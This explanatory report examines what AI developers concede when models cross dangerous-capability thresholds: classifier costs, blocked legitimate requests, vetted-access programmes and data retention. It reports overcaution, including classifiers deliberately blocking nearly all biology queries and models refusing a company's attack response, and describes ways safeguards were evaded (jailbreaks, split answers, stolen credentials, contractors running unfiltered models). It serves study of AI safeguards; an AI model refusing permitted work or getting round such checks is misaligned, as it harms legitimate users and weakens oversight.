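# What conceding a dangerous capability threshold costs an AI developer

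## What a developer concedes when a model crosses a threshold

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Both companies have published a safety framework, a policy in which the company names certain dangerous abilities in advance and commits to stronger safeguards once one of its models has them. These abilities are mainly helping with chemical or biological weapons, helping with cyberattacks, and automating AI research. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Google DeepMind (2025) has a similar framework built on "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" in some domains.

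Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as a set of if-then commitments. If a model exceeds a named level of ability (the capability threshold), the company must apply stricter safeguards against the model's misuse and theft. The developer both runs the tests and interprets the results. It makes a concession when it states that a model has crossed a threshold, or that it will treat the model as if it had. It then takes on expenses and limits on sale that it would have avoided with the opposite finding.

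### From test to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is where the steps are easiest to follow, and OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026. It sets two levels for each capability, High and Critical. A model is High if it significantly adds to the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, defined as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model is Critical if it creates a way of causing such harm that has no ready precedent. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a "novice", someone with basic relevant training, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could give.

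Before a release, OpenAI staff run automated tests, each with a preset score that signals a possible crossing. They test a version of the model that hardly ever refuses and give it the best available tools, because an attacker might manage to do the same. OpenAI still treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can find that the model crossed the threshold, find that it did not, or ask for deeper work such as laboratory studies or outside expert opinion. It considers the scores but isn't bound by them, since OpenAI allows "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. Senior management then accepts or rejects the panel's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

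After a High finding, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases the model, and suitable security controls during development. A Critical finding also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. Under the 2025 text, the company must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, CB-1 for non-novel weapons and CB-2 for novel ones. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain, and then deploy, weapons with catastrophic potential. It reaches CB-2 if it can substitute for one of the few hundred leading specialists, so that a well-funded team no longer has to recruit one to develop a new weapon on the scale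 of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on the risk assessment. The company has also revised its thresholds, changing the one for novel weapons in May 2026 and the one for automated research in April and again in July.

### Three possible findings

A developer can find that a model has not crossed a threshold, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.2-Codex, a programming model that it rated very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold. It can find that a model has crossed the threshold, as OpenAI did in September 2026 for GPT-6 Astra. Or it can make a precautionary concession, in which it says it cannot rule out that the model has crossed the threshold and applies the safeguards anyway.

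Claude Opus 4 is an early example. When Anthropic released it in May 2025, the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), but applied them anyway. They included classifiers, which are separate models that read requests and answers and block those judged dangerous, and more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic's policy at the time required ASL-3 for any model the company had not shown to be far enough below the threshold, so reaching no conclusion had the same practical result as concluding that the model was dangerous.

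OpenAI did the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI's report on the model's tests and safeguards, treated the model as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could help a novice do severe harm. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive safeguards. OpenAI made the same concession for GPT-5 in August 2025 and for later models.

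A developer that says only that it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability mostly keeps the option to reverse its decision. Anthropic reserved the right to remove or adjust the ASL-3 protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. But Anthropic later reported that its own uncertainty had made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act. Public statements can also drop the distinction between failing to rule out a capability and confirming it. OpenAI wrote in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it could not be certain the model had High abilities in cybersecurity, while its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model the first that "hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

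With Astra, some of the safeguards came before the finding. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, said the company could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capabilities. On that basis, OpenAI tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to preliminary evidence.

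### Losing the inability argument

Below a threshold, a developer can justify release with the inability argument, which is simply that the model can't do the harm, so it matters little who uses it or what they ask. OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that it had relied on this argument until then. Its models' limitations had made it confident that they were safe to release even without safeguards, but it expected that to end soon.

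Before conceding the threshold, a developer can argue that its model lacks the dangerous capability, so neither stealing the weights nor jailbreaking the model (tricking it into answering what it was trained to refuse) would give anyone that capability. This takes little work because one argument covers every case. Once the developer concedes the threshold, it has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI does this in a Safeguards Report, in which staff list the ways severe harm could come about, match safeguards to each, give evidence of how well these work and assess the remaining risk. For CB-1, Anthropic's standard is a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using the product or by stealing the weights. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but will not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

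Evidence about safeguards also tends to come as a rate. On OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That still leaves about one request in twelve for the other layers of defence to catch. A developer that can argue its model lacks the dangerous capability doesn't have to explain what happens to the requests the model fails to refuse.

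The loss is partial, since a developer concedes one threshold at a time. OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity and biology but still argued that it fell short of High in AI self-improvement. In July 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but still found it below the threshold for novel weapons. A case for safeguards can also rely partly on inability. To show that a model will not cause harm on its own initiative, OpenAI accepts the claim that the model cannot carry out the necessary tasks unaided.

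### The grey zone

Tests often can't show whether a risk is low or high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and gives biology as its example. Its models pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the biological risk is low, but passing them is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

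The evidence on ChatGPT agent was mixed. It scored below the median expert (42%) at finding errors in published laboratory protocols, but above the average human score (40%) on virology troubleshooting. SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, gave it ten hard questions that depend on searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for the earlier model o3. Seven experts invited by OpenAI thought it gave substantial help to graduate students and other researchers with laboratory experience, but also made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months. OpenAI based its decision on cumulative progress, reasoning that its earlier models were already on the cusp of the threshold and that several steps that each looked minor could together carry a model across it.

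OpenAI had built the ambiguity into its cybersecurity tests. The three tests were professional-level hacking puzzles, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench), and attacks on a simulated network. OpenAI regards excellence on all three as "necessary but not sufficient" for High, partly because the simulated network has none of the active defences of a hardened target. Failing any test therefore puts a model below the threshold, while passing all three means only that OpenAI cannot rule out that the model has reached it.

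The step between those two results can be small. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.2-Codex fell short on operational consistency, and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass everything. The two did equally well on the puzzles. On CVE-Bench, the test that OpenAI pairs with consistency, they scored 87% and 90%, a gap of about one challenge out of the 34 that OpenAI ran. Any threshold has to be set somewhere, and OpenAI did concede when its own criteria required it. Still, it took on substantial burdens because of a difference that might not have appeared on a slightly different test.

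A developer in doubt can also decide that a model has not crossed a threshold. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models and added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. OpenAI, when it was unsure about GPT-5.3-Codex, had conceded the threshold. Both choices may be honest, since the thresholds differ and "significantly help" is a lower bar than replacing a world-leading specialist. But outsiders have little evidence for checking either decision, and if the cost of conceding influences findings at all, it could do so in doubtful cases like these.

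### The concessions so far

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case of a developer leaving the grey zone. In *Path to Astra*, dated September 1, 2026, OpenAI said it now believed the model met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human intervention, find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of all severity levels in many hardened critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

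OpenAI's evidence began with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious and more recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra managed to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it then broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, which required only that the browser open a file. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary user's access to full control.

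This evidence is much stronger than a test score because the attacks worked against real software. It does not quite match the wording of the threshold, though, which refers to many systems, while the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. OpenAI also did not specify how much the experts steered the work. The finding therefore still took judgment, though less than a test score would have required. In the system card for the release, OpenAI (2026) stated without qualification that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level.

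Anthropic and OpenAI both made concessions between May 2025 and September 2026. In March 2026, OpenAI extended its High safeguards for cybersecurity to a general-purpose model for the first time (*GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card*, 2026).

| Date | Developer | Model | Threshold or standard | Developer's wording | Precautionary? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | ASL-3 | "not yet determined" | Yes |
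| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | no "definitive evidence" | Yes |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | High, biology and chemistry | no "definitive evidence" | Yes |
| February 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | Yes |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | CB-1 | "treat the model as having" | By its wording, yes |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | CB-1 | "treat the model as having" | By its wording, yes |
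| August 7, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | "cannot rule out" | Yes |
| September 1, 2026 | OpenAI | Astra | Critical, cybersecurity | "now believe Astra meets" | No |

A developer that concedes its model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold runs classifiers, which use computing power and block some legitimate requests. It may offer the model's most dangerous abilities only to customers it has vetted. It also spends money on protecting the weights from theft, and may have to pause training or release late, as OpenAI did with Astra. The consequences also depend on others. Competitors may make no comparable concession, the developer's finding may trigger legal duties, and governments, customers and investors may penalise or reward the admission. Anthropic called the cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but warned that one company acting alone might find the safeguards at higher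 levels impossible to implement.

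## Classifiers: computing costs and blocked requests

The computing power that classifiers need has fallen sharply since 2025, but they still take up staff time in many parts of a company. Some measures of wrongly blocked requests have fallen too, but biologists and security researchers can find a model almost unusable for their work, and an average barely reflects this.

### What happens to a request

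A classifier is often a language model, smaller than the one it guards. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described how Anthropic trains one. Staff write a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about permitted and forbidden content. For example, the chemistry rules permit explaining high-school lessons but forbid helping someone acquire or purify restricted chemicals. Another model then writes many sample requests and answers, both permitted and forbidden, and the classifier learns from them. To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the rules and generate new samples.

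In the 2025 design, one classifier checked the user's request and another checked the answer as the model wrote it. After every token (a word or part of a word), the second classifier estimated how likely the full answer was to be harmful, and it stopped the model once the estimate passed a set level. This meant Anthropic could still show users an answer as the model wrote it.

Anthropic's current classifiers for Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to the company's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. A user can therefore trigger a classifier with a document that someone else wrote.

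What happens to a flagged request depends on its subject. If a classifier flags a request for offensive cybersecurity work, such as penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses), Anthropic reruns it on the weaker Opus 4.8. Flagged biology questions to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5 instead. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, which could help someone train a copy, get no answer.

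The user sees a notice about the switch, and the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. Changing back may not help, because the flagged request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again. The weaker model also has its own safeguards and may refuse too. Flagged requests made through the API, Anthropic's interface for software developers, go to a weaker model only if the customer has set that up.

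A false positive does less harm when the flagged request is handed to another capable model, because the user still gets an answer. How much the user loses depends on how much weaker that model is than the one they wanted. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, flagged requests went to Opus 4.8, and by August they went to the stronger Opus 5.

Customers may have to pay for requests that are blocked by mistake, though. When a classifier flags a request for biology, for extracting the model's reasoning or for frontier AI development, Anthropic charges for it even if the model has not yet written anything. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that its false positive rates are lowest in these categories. It does not charge for cybersecurity requests blocked at that stage. When a classifier stops an answer midway, the customer pays for the request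 and the part already written, and then separately for the weaker model's answer.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes slower monitoring systems that look for harmful exchanges after users have received their answers. These perform better than the live classifiers because they can use more time and computing power, but they can't intervene immediately. Staff use them to find jailbreaks that the classifiers missed and to measure false positives. When staff find a jailbreak, they generate many similar examples and retrain a classifier on them, aiming to fix the vulnerability within days or weeks.

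Reviewing traffic later also requires storing it. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic for 30 days, including business customers' traffic, and said it would not train models on it. DeepLearning.AI, an education company, reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that some outside evaluators then withheld their private test questions from Fable 5.

A user who thinks a block is a mistake can edit the message and try again, or report it. Reports help Anthropic narrow its classifiers, but the user may have to use the weaker model in the meantime. An organisation with a regular legitimate need can apply for an exemption as a vetted customer.

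### Computing power

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the company's summary of the research. Anthropic said the prototype had withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that works on most harmful questions in a field.

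Sharma and colleagues then trained improved classifiers. On automated tests that included new kinds of jailbreak, the model refused over 95% of attempts with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computing cost of running the model.

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) removed most of that added computation in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Attackers had found ways to make an answer look harmless when it was classified without the question, so the researchers first switched to a single "exchange classifier" that processes both together. This increased computation by half. They then added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges, about a tenth of the traffic, to the exchange classifier.

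In the final system, they replaced the cheap classifier with a probe, a simple calculation on numbers that the main model already produces while it writes. The probe costs almost nothing to run. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it passed on about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compared all four systems:

| System | Computing overhead (older design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
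|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate checks | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

Anthropic estimated in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* that the final system would add roughly 1% to the computing cost of Claude Opus 4. This fits the table, since 3.5% of the original 23.7% is about 0.8%.

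Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a higher figure in the same month, January 2026. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that in some models the bioweapon classifiers were "close to 5% of total inference costs", the costs of running trained models. The two figures can both be right. A separate classifier costs about the same to run alongside any model, so it makes up a larger share of the total when the main model is smaller and cheaper. Anthropic may also not have moved every model to the new system yet.

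Amodei said the expense cut into Anthropic's margins, and he worried that companies might drop their classifiers to save money. But 5% of the total is far below the 2025 figure, which is 19% when measured the same way. The 1% estimate covers only classifiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5 also has classifiers for cybersecurity and for distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), so its total may be higher. Some of that total isn't a cost of conceding a threshold, because Anthropic would have a commercial reason to prevent distillation anyway.

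### Legitimate requests refused

The 2025 classifiers raised the refusal rate on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, by 0.38 percentage points. According to a summary by the website NeuronFeed, the increase was measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. It equals about 19 extra refusals, so the true increase could have been well above or below 0.38 percentage points.

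Cunningham and colleagues tested the 2026 system on a month of real traffic, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The classifiers scored requests without acting on the scores, and the system flagged 0.05% of requests. This is a firmer measurement, but it includes any flagged requests that really were harmful, so the legitimate requests that the system would have refused made up at most 0.05% of all traffic.

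Anthropic called this an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The researchers' own comparison shows a smaller improvement. Their version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, so the new system cut refusals by about a third, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The rate also depends on the score at which a classifier blocks something, which the developer chooses. A developer can always reduce false positives by accepting more missed attacks.

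A classifier with a low false positive rate can still block many legitimate requests. If a developer receives one billion such requests, the classifier blocks 4 million of them at a rate of 0.4% and 500,000 at a rate of 0.05%.

The classifiers look for biology, chemistry and hacking, so the 500,000 false positives fall mostly on people who work in those fields. If they were spread evenly, each user would lose one request in 2,000, or 0.05%, and few would notice. Suppose instead that biologists and security researchers send 5 million of the billion requests and receive 80% of the false positives. The average is the same, but these researchers lose 400,000 requests, or 8% of everything they send, while everyone else loses about one in 10,000. These proportions are invented, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate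 classifiers did.

A low average trigger rate can hide heavy blocking in one field, as it did with Fable 5. At launch, Anthropic said that the model's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Two months later, it said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked", so biologists could hardly use it for biology. Anthropic's reason was that refining the classifiers first would have delayed the release for everyone by weeks or months.

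Biology is hard for a classifier because dangerous and beneficial work can look the same. Developing a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic therefore sets its classifier to also block some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin. In August it narrowed that margin by rewriting the constitution with expert advice and retraining the classifier. In its tests, this reduced biology handovers by about 85%.

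Most of the benefit went to students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Fable 5 still handed over requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic said the model wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, whose researchers had the most to gain from it. Anthropic said in a later help page, which also covers the model's successor, Fable 5.1, that it was still working to reduce false positives.

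After Anthropic suspended and then relaunched Fable 5, programmers on Reddit and elsewhere also complained that its filters blocked many software development tasks, as it-daily reported in *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*. These complaints don't give an error rate, but they suggest that the problem extended beyond biology. Several independent organisations told DeepLearning.AI that they could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. The safeguards that a developer adds after a concession can therefore make it harder for outsiders to check what the model can do.

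Fable 5 also launched with safeguards against frontier AI development that users couldn't see. AI researchers objected strongly, and Anthropic told Fortune in June 2026 that it would make the safeguards visible. It apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and warned that false positives might increase while it refined the classifiers. Mistakes by hidden safeguards are harder to correct because users who don't know that a safeguard has intervened have no reason to report it.

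Long tasks give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. If a classifier wrongly flags 0.05% of requests and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 5% of sessions with 100 requests. An error rate that sounds negligible for single questions can therefore be a nuisance for someone whose AI agent takes hundreds of steps.

OpenAI warned customers about such interruptions before it released Astra. It expected the safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, including for people doing defensive cybersecurity. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on jailbreak tests doesn't show how much legitimate work the model refuses. OpenAI also refuses a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk.

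Another set of classifiers checks Astra's own reasoning and actions for signs of unauthorised activity. If one of them flags a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the task pauses and the user may have to review the action before the task continues. In the API, the task stops. OpenAI said its safety checks could also interrupt long-running agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it did not estimate how often. For API customers, a mistaken stop could be worse than a refused question in a chat, because it may leave a long job half finished with nobody there to approve the next step.

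### Staff time across the company

Holden Karnofsky, who advised Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that even moderate resistance to jailbreaks had needed help from many parts of the company. Engineers had to build the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, keep those systems running smoothly and cheaply, and update them as the classifiers changed. Staff handled complaints about false positives and decided which customers should get exemptions. Others worked with the companies that offer Claude on their own platforms to make sure they ran the same classifiers and followed the same basic rules.

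Many of these people were busy with other priorities, reported to different managers and had their own views on what was dangerous. The Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with several departments to coordinate them. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something like its safety framework, which made the goal official. But he is "pretty uncertain" that the goal was worth all the energy it took.

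Anthropic's safeguards report for its board and the public created further work. When staff considered an exemption or a change to the classifiers, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain it in the next update. Karnofsky thought this was useful because it discouraged changes that would increase risk but did not rule them out.

Testing also takes time, much of it from people outside the company. For the 2025 prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for universal jailbreaks and offered rewards of up to $15,000. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at about 4,700 hours, more than two years of full-time work for one person, with a plausible range of 3,200 to 7,400 hours. Testing the 2026 system took another 1,700 hours, and outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5's safeguards before its launch.

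Little of this effort depends on the number of requests a company handles. A developer with few customers still has to write the rules, test the classifiers, fix new jailbreaks and coordinate its departments, so the cost takes up a larger share of its revenue. Cheaper computing does little to reduce this cost.

### Eleven months without classifiers

Despite this work, Anthropic left a large part of its own traffic uncovered. Anthropic pays contractors to talk to its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an account of the Risk Report that Anthropic published on August 14, 2026, says the new biological classifiers did not run on any of the contractors' traffic from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million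 exchanges.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging. Anthropic therefore had no record of suspicious exchanges to review later. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many of those vendors had no screening that could catch the kind of person the classifiers were meant to stop. Anthropic thought someone with harmful intentions could probably have got a job at one of them.

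Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search every message people sent during those months. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 test transcripts chosen at random. They found a few conversations that could have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

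That conclusion depends heavily on how well Sonnet 5 recognised harmful conversations, because staff read only a tiny fraction of the transcripts. But the gap would be serious even if nobody misused it. In May 2025, Anthropic had listed classifiers "consistent across environments" among its ASL-3 measures for third-party platforms. It had considered how customers might reach the model through other companies, but it missed a route it had set up for its own contractors. Its February 2026 Risk Report had not considered the contractor platforms either. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of what the risk had been in February from "very low" to "low".

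A few contractors also exploited a flaw in the same platforms to get an API key, which they used to run models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, those models included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological classifiers. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and contained it within 90 minutes. Anthropic said that finding the eleven-month gap made it more likely that similar problems remained undetected.

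## Selling to vetted customers only

Developers use trusted access to keep classifiers from blocking legitimate requests from security teams and biologists. They sell everyone a version with the classifiers on, and sell a fuller version only to customers they have vetted. Developers then have to choose whom to admit and keep monitoring what those customers do, and they lose what everyone else would have paid for the fuller version.

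### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to sell the model to the general public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and had found nearly all of them without human steering. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

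Anthropic did not tie this decision to a named threshold in its safety framework, so it wasn't strictly a concession. But it had the same commercial effect, since a dangerous ability led Anthropic to hold back a finished model.

Only members of Project Glasswing, a scheme for securing important software, could use the model. Anthropic started with eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Members were to look for flaws in their own systems and in open-source code. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, members would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

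On June 2 Anthropic extended the scheme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), an organisation qualified only if a successful attack on its code could be catastrophic, and for most members Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members also had to meet security requirements before they got access, but Anthropic did not list them.

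In the same post, Anthropic wrote that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against cyber misuse, and that it had not yet built them and knew of no other developer that had. A week later it put Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model, on general sale and released Claude Mythos 5 to partners who already had the Preview, as Fortune reported. The two use the same underlying model with different safeguards.

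Anthropic had said the hard part was making safeguards both strong and precise. With Fable 5, it prioritized strength over precision, which left biologists worse off.

Anthropic has kept this split, except while a US government order had both models offline, and by November 2026 it had reached version 5.2 of each. Buyers of the general version lose little outside the restricted fields. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page lists scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research tasks. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene.

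Anthropic has also replaced the hand-picked membership list. Since October 6, security professionals have been able to apply to its Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers of access, and Glasswing members are moving into a tier called Specialized Access. Biologists apply to a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. The cyber program provides classifiers that block less on Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well as Mythos, so a vetted customer may be using the same model as everyone else with fewer restrictions.

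### Astra and Daybreak Blue

OpenAI planned from the start to release Astra this way, as one model whose limits depend on the account. Ordinary customers get Astra with its full cyber safeguards. A small group of "alpha testers" gets its advanced cybersecurity abilities first, and OpenAI then widens access through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published results for Astra on a test of recent browser flaws came from the Daybreak Blue configuration, so ordinary customers should not expect the same performance.

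*OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the testers are people and organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. They include the US government and companies already in OpenAI's trusted-access programme for cybersecurity. OpenAI declined to name them, and its announcement didn't give a price or the number admitted. The company said it would watch how the model performed in this group and admit more customers once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration".

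Legitimate defenders outside the vetted group can be left without help, and they may not have time to apply for an exemption during an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond to the attack, but the models refused, so it turned to an open-source Chinese model. Anthropic lost the work to a competitor, and its safeguards did not hinder the attackers.

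### Lost sales and the cost of vetting

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public nine weeks after launching Mythos Preview. Its revenue for that quarter was about $11.6 billion, calculated from the next quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, which was 45% higher. For each 1% that a general release of Mythos Preview would have added to sales, the nine-week wait cost Anthropic roughly $80 million in revenue.

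It is unclear how much a general release of Mythos Preview would have added to Anthropic's revenue. Anthropic depends heavily on new models. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter. But customers who couldn't buy Mythos Preview could still buy Claude Opus, and Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the quarter when it held Mythos back.

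The credits cost Anthropic less than they might appear to. If members had used all $100 million within the quarter, the total would have been under 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. That total is also based on prices Anthropic set, and the company's actual expense was the computing power.

Neither company has said what vetting costs, but it could become expensive at the scale Anthropic expects. After admitting its first 50 or so members, Anthropic took eight weeks to add the next 150. It expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers will need the most advanced cyber abilities. At 150 every eight weeks, admitting the first 100,000 would take about a century. Anthropic can speed this up by taking applications and sorting customers into tiers, but each admission still needs some checking, and a small open-source project may need as much checking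 as a bank while spending far less.

### Customers who won't let Anthropic keep their data

Vetting establishes who a customer is, but not who is using the customer's account. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) reported that Anthropic has seen people misuse its models with stolen business credentials. Requests made with stolen credentials can look ordinary when viewed one at a time, and so can the requests in an attack that sends hundreds of slight variations of a blocked request, hoping one gets through.

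Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from Mythos-class models for 30 days to find such patterns. These models include Fable, so the rule applies to far more than vetted customers. Automated systems scan the stored text. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that only a small set of approved reviewers can read flagged conversations, and that a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic argued that it needed to store data for "a meaningful period of time", but did not explain why it chose 30 days.

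Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. The new rule overrode those contracts for Mythos-class models, with no opt-out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*. Companies in regulated industries often understood Anthropic's reasons but still couldn't accept the rule, because they would have had to notify their own customers, rework contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material.

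Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 as a result, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Nvidia, one of the first Glasswing partners, limited Anthropic's models to less sensitive work and used its own models for proprietary projects, Global Security Mag's *Palantir, Nvidia and Booz Allen restrict AI models over data security concerns* reported. The consultancy Booz Allen barred staff from using Anthropic's commercial model for cybersecurity work on proprietary software. Palantir, which offers Claude through its own software, pressed for an irrevocable guarantee of zero data retention before it would offer the latest model.

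Some security specialists thought the resistance would fade. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared it to early worries about cloud computing, which died down as people got used to storing data on other companies' servers. Steven Swift of Suzu Labs thought any leading developer would gain little from offering true zero retention.

In August, OpenAI promised approved business customers zero data retention on its most capable models. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for spotting misuse across many requests without letting OpenAI staff read them.

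Anthropic changed its approach on September 1. Under its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer stores 30 days of data in its own cloud account and holds the encryption keys. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers. Eight members of a financial-sector security group that includes security chiefs from Goldman Sachs and Citi spent months working on the conditions a large bank would need.

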